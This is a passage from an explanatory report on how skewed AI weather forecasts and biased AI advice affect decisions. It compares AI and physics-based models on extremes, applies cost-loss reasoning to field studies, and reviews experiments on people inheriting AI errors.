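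This is a good argument, but smoothing can't fully explain why HRES did better on record days. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a physics-based model produced 34°C or 41°C with exactly the right odds. Nothing in the starting conditions determines which will occur, so its forecasts would average 35.4°C on the days that reached 41°C. Its typical error on those days would be slightly larger than the AI model's (6.3°C compared with 5.6°C). HRES must have had some other advantage. Its tendency to forecast too many heat records would help. It may also have benefited from the reference data, because the European Centre produces its analysis with the same physics-based model, so the forecasts share some errors with the analysis used to check them.

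Comparing ensembles avoids the problem of smoothing. Wessel and colleagues tested two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They counted a record as missed if it was hotter than every run in the ensemble.

Judged against the operational analysis, the European Centre's ensemble missed 39 to 45 per cent of heat records, depending on the lead time. WeatherNext 2 missed 9 to 17 per cent and WeatherGen 11 to 21 per cent. The AI ensembles had more runs (64 and 56, compared with 50), but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

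The AI ensembles also missed fewer records than the European Centre's ensemble at 5,778 weather stations, but the gap was smaller. They missed 50 to 52 per cent, while the European Centre's ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent. All the forecasts did worse at the stations than in the first comparison, probably because a thermometer measures one spot and a model represents a whole grid square. The AI ensembles may also have lost an advantage, since developers had trained them partly on the same kind of analysis used in the first comparison.

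They were also better calibrated, meaning their probabilities more closely matched how often records occurred. Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the European Centre's ensemble predicted, compared with 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2. So in 2022, by the same analysis, the Centre's single run forecast too many heat records and its ensemble forecast too few. Claims about how "the physics-based model" handles extremes therefore need to specify whether they refer to the single run or the ensemble.

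Weather services usually correct an ensemble forecast for its past errors before issuing it. After a standard correction, the European Centre's ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of records in the analysis, about the same as the AI ensembles. But it then implied too many records, and the AI ensembles still scored better overall on whether a record would occur.

The result is less clear when ERA5 is the reference. The two AI ensembles did better on some measures and worse on others, and the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting whether a record would occur at midnight Greenwich time. By contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics-based ensemble in 2020 when judged against ERA5 and lost to it when judged against the operational analysis.

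The two datasets often disagree about whether a record was broken. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. This is why the station results matter, though they are not fully independent because both datasets also draw on station measurements.

### Wind, and heat far beyond the record

A record can be broken by a tenth of a degree or by five degrees. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on both kinds of event in 2022. They used a score that covers all days, so it counts both misses and false alarms. They measured how far a value exceeded the record in standard deviations of the most extreme values from past years, because five degrees is a bigger departure in some climates than in others.

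When scored against ERA5, all four AI ensembles beat the European Centre's ensemble on heat and cold records. Their scores for record heat were 18 to 34 per cent better two days ahead and 2 to 10 per cent better ten days ahead. For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record, their scores were 55 to 62 per cent better two days ahead.

That last result is weaker evidence against an implicit cap than it sounds, because it rests on only 28 cases (a case is one grid point at one time) and most of the improvement came from avoiding false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ones. For extreme cold, the AI ensembles did improve forecasts of the events that occurred, and WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the error score.

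The AI ensembles had more trouble with wind. Three of them beat the physics-based ensemble on wind records two days ahead, by 16 to 19 per cent, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29 per cent worse. Two of those three did slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble ten days ahead on winds two standard deviations beyond the record. This fits earlier findings, which Biegert and colleagues summarise, that AI models forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones well but understate their strength.

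The best AI ensembles now forecast record heat at least as well as the leading physics-based ensemble, and probably better, so these results do not show that AI models are worse at extremes in general. Single-valued AI forecasts do understate extremes, and the evidence on strong winds is mixed for both types. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the ensemble studies tested extreme rainfall.

### A pull towards an older climate

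An ensemble removes the smoothing, but its training data can still skew it in a different way. Landsberg and Barnes found, for example, that FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather forecast temperatures that are too low. Unlike smoothing, this skew shifts the average over all days.

Nine days ahead, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts were on average 0.91°C too cold, and the hottest tenth of Pangu-Weather's were 0.34°C too cold. In the coldest tenth, FourCastNet had almost no bias and Pangu-Weather was 0.12°C too warm. Landsberg and Barnes point out that the training data held two to three times as many examples of today's cold extremes as of today's hot ones.

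An error of 0.9°C can greatly change the forecast odds of a record. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The chance of breaking the record is then about 7 per cent. If a model's whole curve is 0.9°C too low, its estimate is below 3 per cent.

The best evidence that the training climate causes this comes from an experiment by Rackow and colleagues (2024), which Landsberg and Barnes describe. Rackow's team ran Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, in the climates of 1955, 2023 and a warmer 2049. The models were generally too warm in 1955, slightly too cold in 2023 and much too cold in 2049, whereas a general cold bias would have made them too cold in all three.

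The pattern differs between models, however. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on all the weather of 2020, GraphCast was slightly too cold, HRES was too cold at long lead times, and FuXi was too warm beyond seven days. ACE2, an AI climate model from the research institute Ai2, takes the carbon dioxide level as an input, but its winters for 1996 to 2010 were still 0.35°C too cold. Its error was larger in the coldest weather than in the hottest, and largest in the places and seasons that had warmed most. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, found that most were too cold between 2015 and 2024, although some performed better in the newer climate than others.

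More recent training data may reduce the problem. Wessel and colleagues tested a version of WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, and its probabilities for heat records in 2022 were almost exactly right. But one year is not enough to show how quickly a model goes out of date.

### Where forecasts are less reliable

A global average can also hide differences between places. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Linsenmeier and Shrader, who found that a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a poor country. It also cites a comparison with HRES in which the AI model AIFS improved forecasts overall, but more in wealthy and densely populated regions.

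Masi and Balestriero's results seem to contradict this. They compared the errors of six AI models by country, region and income, and found larger errors in richer countries for forecasts two or more days ahead. But they measured raw error, which tends to be higher where the weather is more changeable. Many poor countries are in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from day to day, so even an uninformative forecast is seldom far off. They also looked at temperature and pressure high above the ground, which may not match what people experience at the surface.

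The models' forecasts were compared with the ERA5 reanalysis, which the models were also trained on, so mistakes they share with ERA5 do not count as errors. This matters most in regions with few instruments, where ERA5 consists largely of estimates from a physics-based model. For example, reanalyses show the southern and central Amazon becoming much drier, but direct observations do not. In *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences*, McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2024) warn that developers who work without weather scientists often treat ERA5 as the single source of truth.

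Rich countries also have gaps in their weather observations. McGovern and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning system that relies on the US radar network. Many counties in the south-east have poor radar coverage near the ground, so the system could miss tornadoes there even if it were highly accurate overall.

Squared-error training should favour places with changeable weather, because the largest errors occur there. Mozaffari and colleagues suggest that the training itself favours well-observed regions, but this is doubtful because ERA5 has a value at every grid point, whether or not there is a weather station nearby, and developers usually weight the points by area.

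For heat records, both AI ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested beat the European Centre's raw ensemble in every region, but by very different amounts. WeatherNext 2's score was more than 30 per cent better in Asia, and its smallest gains were in Africa and the southern part of the Southern Hemisphere. WeatherGen's advantage in Australia was only 1 or 2 per cent.

### Which services run AI models

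The European Centre began running AIFS as part of its regular service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own AI models in December 2025. Both still run physics-based models. Masi and Balestriero note that Google uses AI forecasts in its weather app.

Most AI models also still need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they can start a forecast. In an interview for *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study of records, called its results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who did not take part in the study, told Tandon that the three AI models it tested belong to an older generation.

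### What a single number can tell a user

A forecast of 35.4°C doesn't show whether the temperature is almost certain to be between 35 and 36°C or has a one-in-five chance of reaching 41°C. The number could be an average, a median or a single run of a physics-based model, and weather apps seldom indicate which.

An average suits a user who adds up many forecasts, like the gas supplier planning for a whole winter, if the model has no cold bias. But someone deciding whether to open a cooling centre at 40°C needs the probability of reaching 40°C. How high that probability must be to justify opening the centre depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

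A single forecast of a record is still informative, but how informative depends on the model. In 2022, about seven in ten of the heat records Aurora forecast occurred, compared with about one in three for HRES. But Aurora missed nearly three-quarters of the heat records that occurred, so when a heatwave threatens, an Aurora forecast below the record is weak evidence that the record won't be broken.

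A weather service can recover some of the missing probability if it has kept its old forecasts. It can look up the days when the model predicted about 35°C in similar conditions and count how many passed 40°C. Biegert and colleagues' statistical correction uses the same idea, and its results suggest that a smoothed forecast still contains much of the information about extremes. But they tested the correction on the same year of outcomes they used to build it, so a service forecasting future weather would probably gain less.

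## When does a skewed forecast lead to a harmful decision?

A city deciding whether to open cooling centres before a heatwave must weigh the cost of opening them against the harm they would prevent. Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to analyse such choices and work out when a forecast error changes a decision and how much that change costs. Several field studies have measured how people respond to real forecasts and what happens when those forecasts are wrong, though most of the forecasts studied did not come from AI.

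### The cost-loss model

Suppose that protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if a certain event happens, and that the event has a probability of *p*. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* for certain. Someone who does not take it loses *pL* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If *C* is 10 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 10 per cent. Suppose the true probability is 15 per cent, but a model forecasts 8 per cent. Users who trust the forecast will not protect themselves, so their expected cost is 15 instead of 10.

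The same seven-point error doesn't change the decision when the true probability is far from the threshold. If the true probability is 50 per cent and the model gives 43, users still take the precaution. If the true probability is 9 per cent and the model gives 2, they still rightly skip it.

A user's threshold determines whether a forecast that is too high or one that is too low can harm her. Suppose the true probability is still 15 per cent, but protection costs a second user 20, so her threshold is 20 per cent. She should not protect herself, and a forecast of 8 per cent does her no harm. A forecast of 22 per cent would lead her to spend 20 to avoid an expected loss of 15. That forecast would not harm the first user, who should take the precaution anyway.

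In the earlier heat-record example, a model that ran 0.9°C too cool cut the forecast chance of a record from about 7 per cent to below 3. A city that opens its cooling centres at 5 per cent would wrongly keep them closed, but a city that waits for 10 per cent would keep them closed with either forecast.

The total harm depends on how often the probability falls near the threshold. Suppose that it varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40 per cent. For the user with a threshold of 10 per cent, the average costs are:

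| Forecast used | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| None (protect every day) | 10.00 |
| Accurate probabilities | 8.75 |
| Probabilities 3.5 points too low | 8.90 |
| Probabilities 7 points too low | 9.36 |
| Probabilities 10 points too low | 10.00 |

Doubling the skew from 3.5 to 7 points quadruples the extra cost, from 0.15 to 0.61, because a larger skew changes the decision on more days and the average mistake costs more. A small skew therefore does little harm to any one user, and in this example the forecast remains worth having until its probabilities are 10 points too low. If the user knew the probabilities were 7 points too low, she could take precautions whenever the forecast exceeded 3 per cent, and the skew would cost her nothing.

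### Temperature forecasts and deaths

In the United States, forecasts that made dangerous weather seem milder than it was appear to have cost lives. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, combined records of all deaths in the contiguous states from April 2005 to July 2017 with the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts for the following day. These were conventional forecasts, not the output of the new AI models. The researchers compared days in the same county and month, allowing for the actual temperature and rainfall, and counted deaths over six days. They estimated the following changes in deaths per 100,000 people for each degree of error:

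| Forecast average temperature | Forecast too cool | Forecast too warm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 | +0.013* |
| 0 to 15°C | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| 15 to 30°C | +0.013* | +0.002 |
| Above 30°C | +0.073* | +0.002 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

About 2.2 people per 100,000 died on an average day, so the figure of 0.073 is about 3 per cent of one day's deaths. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers took official heat warnings into account, so people seem to have responded to the temperature forecast itself.

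If errors in the two directions have such different effects, they do not cancel out. These estimates imply 0.075 extra deaths per 100,000 when a forecast is 1°C too cool on one hot day and 1°C too warm on another, even though it is right on average. They imply 0.146 when the forecast is 1°C too cool on both days. By this calculation, a consistent cool skew on hot days does about twice as much harm as random errors of the same size.

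However, the study did not test a consistent skew. Its forecasts were only 0.04°C too cool on average, so it measured the effect of errors that people had no reason to expect. People might learn to adjust to a forecast that was always too cool, though they would take a long time to notice a skew of half a degree.

The direction of the effect is also less certain than the table suggests. Shrader and colleagues controlled for actual temperature in 5°C bands. Within a band, days with forecasts that were too cool tended to be hotter, so the heat itself may have caused some of the deaths. With 1°C bands, the effect of forecasts that were too cool shrank and the effect of forecasts that were too warm grew, although the average of the two stayed the same. The evidence that forecast errors on hot days cause deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence that only one kind of error does.

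Very hot days are also rare. Across the country, the average temperature was forecast to exceed 30°C on only about six days a year. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the spread of forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year, but only about 50 of them on those days. Most of the benefit would come from ordinary warm and cool days, because they are much more common, even though each error does less harm.

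### Monsoon forecasts and farmers

Farmers have to decide how much to plant before they know what the weather will be. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. The researchers offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast, about 40 days in advance, of when the 2022 monsoon would begin. They offered farmers in another 50 villages insurance against a late monsoon, and the remaining 100 villages received nothing. The forecast used a statistical method from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Farmers learned that it had been within a week of the actual start in 37 of the past 50 years.

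The forecast was for the monsoon to start in mid-June, about the average date, but farmers' own expectations differed by up to four weeks. Burlig and colleagues divided the farmers into three groups by when they had expected it to start. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so the forecast was bad news for the third who had expected the earliest start. They planted 0.48 hectares less than farmers with similar expectations in villages without the forecast, a cut of 22 per cent of the average area. The forecast was good news for the third who had expected the latest start. They planted 0.44 hectares more (21 per cent) and raised their total spending by 31 per cent. The increase in land was less statistically certain than the cut.

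The forecast only partly changed farmers' beliefs. On average, the expectations of farmers who received it were 26 per cent closer to the actual date than those of farmers who did not. Even this partial change went with large changes in planting, so a skewed forecast could considerably affect farmers' investments without fully convincing them.

The monsoon arrived when forecast, and the farmers benefited. Food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent, and an overall welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant gain. The trial therefore shows how strongly farmers respond to a forecast, but not how much they would have lost from a wrong one. If the monsoon had come late, the farmers who had expanded would have spent more on a poor season.

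Government forecasts have also influenced Indian farmers. *Forecasting Profitability* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2014) combined the India Meteorological Department's monsoon rainfall forecasts with two farm surveys, one of six villages from 2005 to 2011 and one of more than 2,000 farmers across the country. The forecasts had some predictive power in certain places and little in others. Farmers invested more at planting when the forecast was favorable, and they responded more strongly where forecasts had been more accurate.

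This suggests that farmers had some idea of how reliable the forecast was in their area. But a forecast can track the good and bad years closely and still be too optimistic every year, so giving more weight to forecasts that track the years well does not remove a skew.

Rosenzweig and Udry quote a 2012 press report about Laxman Vishwanath Wadale, a farmer from Maharashtra who spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser after the weather department stood by its prediction of a normal monsoon. The rains then fell well short. This anecdote covers only one bad year, so it does not show that the forecasts were consistently too optimistic.

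An overly optimistic forecast might even raise farmers' average profits. In the 2013 version of *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry estimated that farmers invested only about a third of the amount that would maximise expected profit. A slightly too optimistic forecast would push them towards that amount. But many farmers invest less because they have no insurance and could not survive a failed season. The simple cost-loss model ignores this risk because it counts only the average cost. The two versions of the paper differ on whether accurate forecasts make profits more variable (2013) or less (2014).

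A wrong forecast can hurt people other than the farmer who relies on it. In *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle*, Rosenzweig and Udry argue that a forecast of good rain leads more labourers to stay in their villages instead of looking for work elsewhere, which can lower wages at planting time. If the rain then fails, the forecast can deepen the fall in harvest wages, presumably because more people are competing for less work. Indian data from 2005 to 2010 fitted this account.

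### Exaggerating a risk on purpose

Some forecasters have deliberately overstated the chance of rain, a practice known as wet bias. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, forecast a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 per cent of the time. This made commercial sense because viewers blame a forecaster for unexpected rain but seldom complain about unexpected sunshine.

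In the cost-loss model, exaggerating the risk can hurt people who know their own costs but cannot help them. Someone with a threshold of 10 per cent would pay 10 for protection against an expected loss of 5. People with thresholds below 5 per cent or above 20 per cent would act the same either way. Exaggeration can help only if people would otherwise take too little care, perhaps because they underestimate how dangerous heat is or because other people would bear the loss.

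The American mortality study gives little support for exaggerating heat. Forecasts that were too warm on very hot days had no clear effect on deaths in either direction, but they changed how people spent their time. For each extra degree in the forecast, at the same actual temperature, people had about 40 minutes less leisure and did more housework and other work at home. Household electricity use also rose slightly, and people apparently got no protection from these changes. The forecast errors were accidental, though, and a deliberate public campaign might work differently.

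Frequent false alarms may also make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. Those places may differ in other ways, but an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) also found that very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a program that sometimes recommended salt unnecessarily. Very low rates of false alarms also led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

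A few needless warnings therefore probably do not destroy trust. But a forecaster who wants people to be careful does not have to distort the probability. She can report a 10 per cent chance of dangerous heat and advise frail people to take precautions at that level. People who would act only at a higher probability can still use the same forecast.

### How forecasters treat AI guidance

Professional forecasters usually compare several models, so they could correct a skew before a forecast reaches the public. Mariana Cains and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about new AI tools for predicting hail and types of storm. The forecasters developed trust in the tools over time rather than accepting or rejecting them at first sight. This is encouraging, but interviews cannot show how often forecasters follow a skewed tool in practice.

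In *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate*, McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024) also stress experience with a model, along with evidence that it performs well and without bias in extreme events. They warn that forecasters and emergency managers may use AI differently when they have too much information or only seconds to decide.

One example from McGovern and colleagues is a neural network that officials in Texas have used since the late 2000s to predict when cold water will stun sea turtles. Most stunned turtles die unless rescued. When the network predicts dangerous cold, agencies call in volunteers, and barge operators voluntarily stop sailing through the affected waters. Barges first stopped in January 2010, with 48 hours' notice, and the network now gives up to 120 hours. The cost-loss model applies directly here. If the predicted water temperature were slightly too high,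 rescuers might start too late, and if it were slightly too low, barges might stop unnecessarily. McGovern and colleagues do not report that either has happened.

They say that biased training data could harm people who act on AI forecasts, but they give no example of this happening. An earlier paper, *Why we need to focus on developing ethical, responsible, and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2022), explains one way it could. Hail and tornado records contain more reports from densely populated areas, so a model trained on them may predict too few storms in the countryside. This harm is also only a possibility, and none of the field studies above links a death or a lost harvest to a skewed AI forecast.

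The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that AI forecasts are harmless. The large weather services have run global AI models routinely only since 2025. To trace a death to a skewed forecast, an investigator would have to show that a better forecast would have changed someone's decision. Shrader and colleagues needed 13.6 million daily county records to estimate the effect of errors of about one degree, and they still could not identify which deaths the errors had caused.

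## Do people copy an AI's consistent errors, and do they keep them afterwards?

Field records seldom show how much a forecast influenced a decision. In an experiment, researchers can invent an AI system, decide exactly where it errs, and compare people who see its advice with people who don't. They can also take the AI away and see whether people keep making the same errors.

### A diagnosis task with a built-in error

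Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained 2,500 cells, some dark and some light. If most were dark, the patient had the disease, though half the participants learned the opposite rule. The share of dark cells was 80, 70, 60, 40, 30 or 20 per cent, so anyone who looked carefully could find the right answer.

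After some practice, participants in the first two experiments classified 60 images, ten of each kind. Half the participants saw a label above each image, "positive" or "negative", which supposedly came from an AI. The label was right for 50 images and wrong for the ten with 40 per cent dark cells, which were all labelled positive.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels misclassified 2.2 of these ten images on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other images.

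The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 images that everyone classified without the AI. In the third, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, some using the AI first and others using it second. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the second experiment's design, this time with an AI that always erred on images with 60 per cent dark cells. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image on which the AI erred. The 2026 figures for AI users cover only those not warned about AI errors.

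| | With the AI on | Afterwards, with the AI off | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its error after they stopped using it. In the second experiment of 2023, a little under half of the extra errors remained, and in the third, nearly all did. The effect may have been stronger in the third experiment because a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, rather than a sixth, but Vicente and Matute did not test this.

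People varied widely in how many errors they copied. In the second experiment, the standard deviation was 39 percentage points around a mean of 35%, which suggests that some participants copied nearly every error and others hardly any. People also copied more errors on the last five of the ten images than on the first five.

Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58 per cent of those who used it said they had noticed errors, and in the third, about 81 per cent of all participants said so. In 2026, unwarned participants who had noticed errors put the AI's error rate at about 19 per cent on average, close to the true figure of 17. Like the people in Kovach and colleagues' face experiment, they could judge roughly how often the AI was wrong and still follow it when it was wrong.

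### Why people can learn a consistent error

One explanation is that participants treated the labels as examples and learned from them. The rule in the instructions, "positive if more than 50 per cent of the cells are dark", matches 50 of the AI's 60 labels, while a cut-off of 35 per cent matches all 60. Someone who trusted the labels and doubted their own perception would have good reason to adopt the 35 per cent cut-off and could keep using it without the AI.

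Random errors don't follow such a rule. If the ten wrong labels had been scattered over the six kinds of image, each kind would have had only one or two wrong labels out of ten. The correct cut-off, 50 per cent, would still have matched the labels best, so a person who learned from them would have ended up with the right rule.

The results fit this explanation. The instructions did not say how to classify an image with exactly half its cells dark, but a person using a cut-off of 35 per cent should call it positive. Vicente and Matute included five such images in the part without the AI. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. In the third, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

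The pattern of mistakes also counts against the explanation that people had simply stopped looking carefully while the AI was on and needed time to start again. In the third experiment, people who had just lost the AI misclassified 33 per cent of images with 40 per cent dark cells, but only 1 per cent of images with 60 per cent. Both kinds of image are equally far from an even split, so careless people should have misjudged them about equally often.

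However, Vicente and Matute compared a skewed AI with no AI, not with one that made the same number of random errors. The claim that people would not have learned random errors is therefore a reasonable deduction from the design, not a tested result. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, mention a principle from survey research that might strengthen the effect, which is that people expect a system's suggestions to follow some logic and so may assume that a repeated mistake has a reason. They did not test this either.

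The experiments also do not show whether people would learn the same error from a person. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* suggests they might not. Its participants changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11 per cent of the time when another person did, and there was no evidence that they learned a bias from other people.

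### How recommendations lower the bar for evidence

An AI can also change how much evidence people need before they say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates this threshold from the ability to tell one kind of case from another.

Suppose an analyst checks 200 files, of which 100 really match a suspect. To her, each file has some apparent strength of match. For files that don't match, this strength follows a bell curve centred on 0, and for files that do, a bell curve centred on 1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. She could set her threshold at 1 or at 0:

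| Threshold | Matches found | Matches missed | Wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| 0 | 84 | 16 | 50 | 66 |

Her accuracy is 67 per cent either way, so an accuracy score would not show that she makes about three times as many false accusations with the lower threshold.

Researchers calculate both quantities from the share of true matches a person accepts (*H*) and the share of non-matches she accepts (*F*):

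sensitivity *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. In the example, *d′* stays at 1 and *c* falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured these quantities in 290 people from the United Kingdom. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some sets contained misleading words. A control group had no help. Three groups received recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70 per cent of the time. One of these groups received only the recommendations, another also received explanations, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendations.

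Benk and Miller found that the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But compared with the control group, *c* was 0.19 lower for people who saw the recommendation alone, 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those who saw it with the tools. These shifts are between a fifth and a third of the shift in the analyst's case. People who had only the tools set about the same threshold as the control group, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

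The shift grew with use, as copying did in the tissue experiments. Each person completed ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten without. People who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, lowered their thresholds from the first stage to the second, but the control group did not.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but it isn't necessarily harmful. The control group was cautious and missed real themes more often than it accepted false ones, so a lower threshold brought people closer to an even balance between the two errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, as in the cost-loss model. A forensic analyst, for example, would probably want to stay cautious.

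The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Benk and Miller don't report whether GPT-4 wrongly found themes more often than it missed them. If it did, participants may have copied that skew. If not, seeing any recommendation may have been enough to make them accept weaker evidence.

### Biased advice about job applicants

Unlike the tissue and word tasks, hiring often has no correct answer, which may make biased advice harder to resist. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, the advice scored applicants with a Turkish background about ten points below equally qualified Germans, and the participants' edits show how much of that bias they accepted.

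Participants who saw biased scores lowered the German applicants' scores in the matched pairs and raised the Turkish applicants' scores, which narrowed the gap by about 6 points on average. Those who saw fair scores made similar changes, worth between 1 and 2 points. Participants therefore corrected for about 4 points of the bias, leaving roughly 6 of the original 10.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much closer copying. Their 528 American participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to favour one group.

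Everyone made one choice without AI, and then three more with advice that was balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. To set the moderate level, Wilson and colleagues had real language models rank résumés and measured how often White candidates came out on top. They also reversed the bias for some participants. These are the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager and systems analyst:

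| AI's advice | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants who chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

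Participants matched the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted only slightly when it was complete. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor followed them to some extent. When the advice for high-status jobs completely favoured non-White candidates, participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of White candidates than without AI.

But the study's design made the advice easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so an undecided participant lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. No single choice was a mistake, so this isn't over-reliance in the strict sense. The harm is visible only across many choices, when one group loses nearly all the ties. Employers face close calls between good applicants, so the result matters in practice, but it doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's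 advice.

Participants may not have been very attentive either. They chose the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of the original trials, which Wilson and colleagues excluded. The two hiring experiments also measured different things. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach let people adjust a score by a few points, while Wilson and colleagues had them choose between candidates.

### Do people prefer advice that fits their stereotypes?

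The researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc have proposed that people follow an AI's recommendations selectively, and more readily when the recommendations fit a stereotype they already hold. They call this selective adherence. If they are right, people don't follow whatever an AI recommends, though the hiring results might suggest they do. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach report that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study found no general automation bias, but that participants were more likely to follow a negative rating when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

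If this is common, human reviewers with a prejudice would correct the errors that conflict with it and let through those that agree with it, which are the errors that most need review.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach looked for the same pattern and found only weak signs of it. They compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the total size of each participant's edits for each of two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and it accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. But total size is a poor test of selective adherence, because someone who raised a Turkish applicant by ten points counted the same as someone who lowered him by ten. Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were also less likely to report a bias, but those feelings explained little of the variation in reporting.

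Wilson and colleagues' results count more clearly against selective adherence. When the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, in line with American stereotypes, 90 per cent of participants chose a White majority, and when it recommended only non-White candidates, 91 per cent chose a non-White majority. For low-status jobs, the figures were 86 per cent when the recommendations matched the stereotype and 85 per cent when they went against it. Neither participants' stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations helped predict their choices.

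This does not rule out selective adherence. Without AI, these participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates, so they may have had little prejudice for the advice to reinforce, or been careful not to show it. People with stronger views might behave differently. The evidence so far consists of one positive finding, one weak one and one fairly clear negative one, so selective adherence probably depends on the people and the task.

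Whether people catch an AI's errors may depend more on their attitudes to AI than on their attitudes to the people it judges. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic characteristics.

### How far the results apply, and for how long

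Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and they had little to lose. A doctor who could harm a patient might take more care. Money alone may not make people more careful, though. Beck and colleagues found that bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, although payments helped somewhat in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments. People in Beck and colleagues' task also accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

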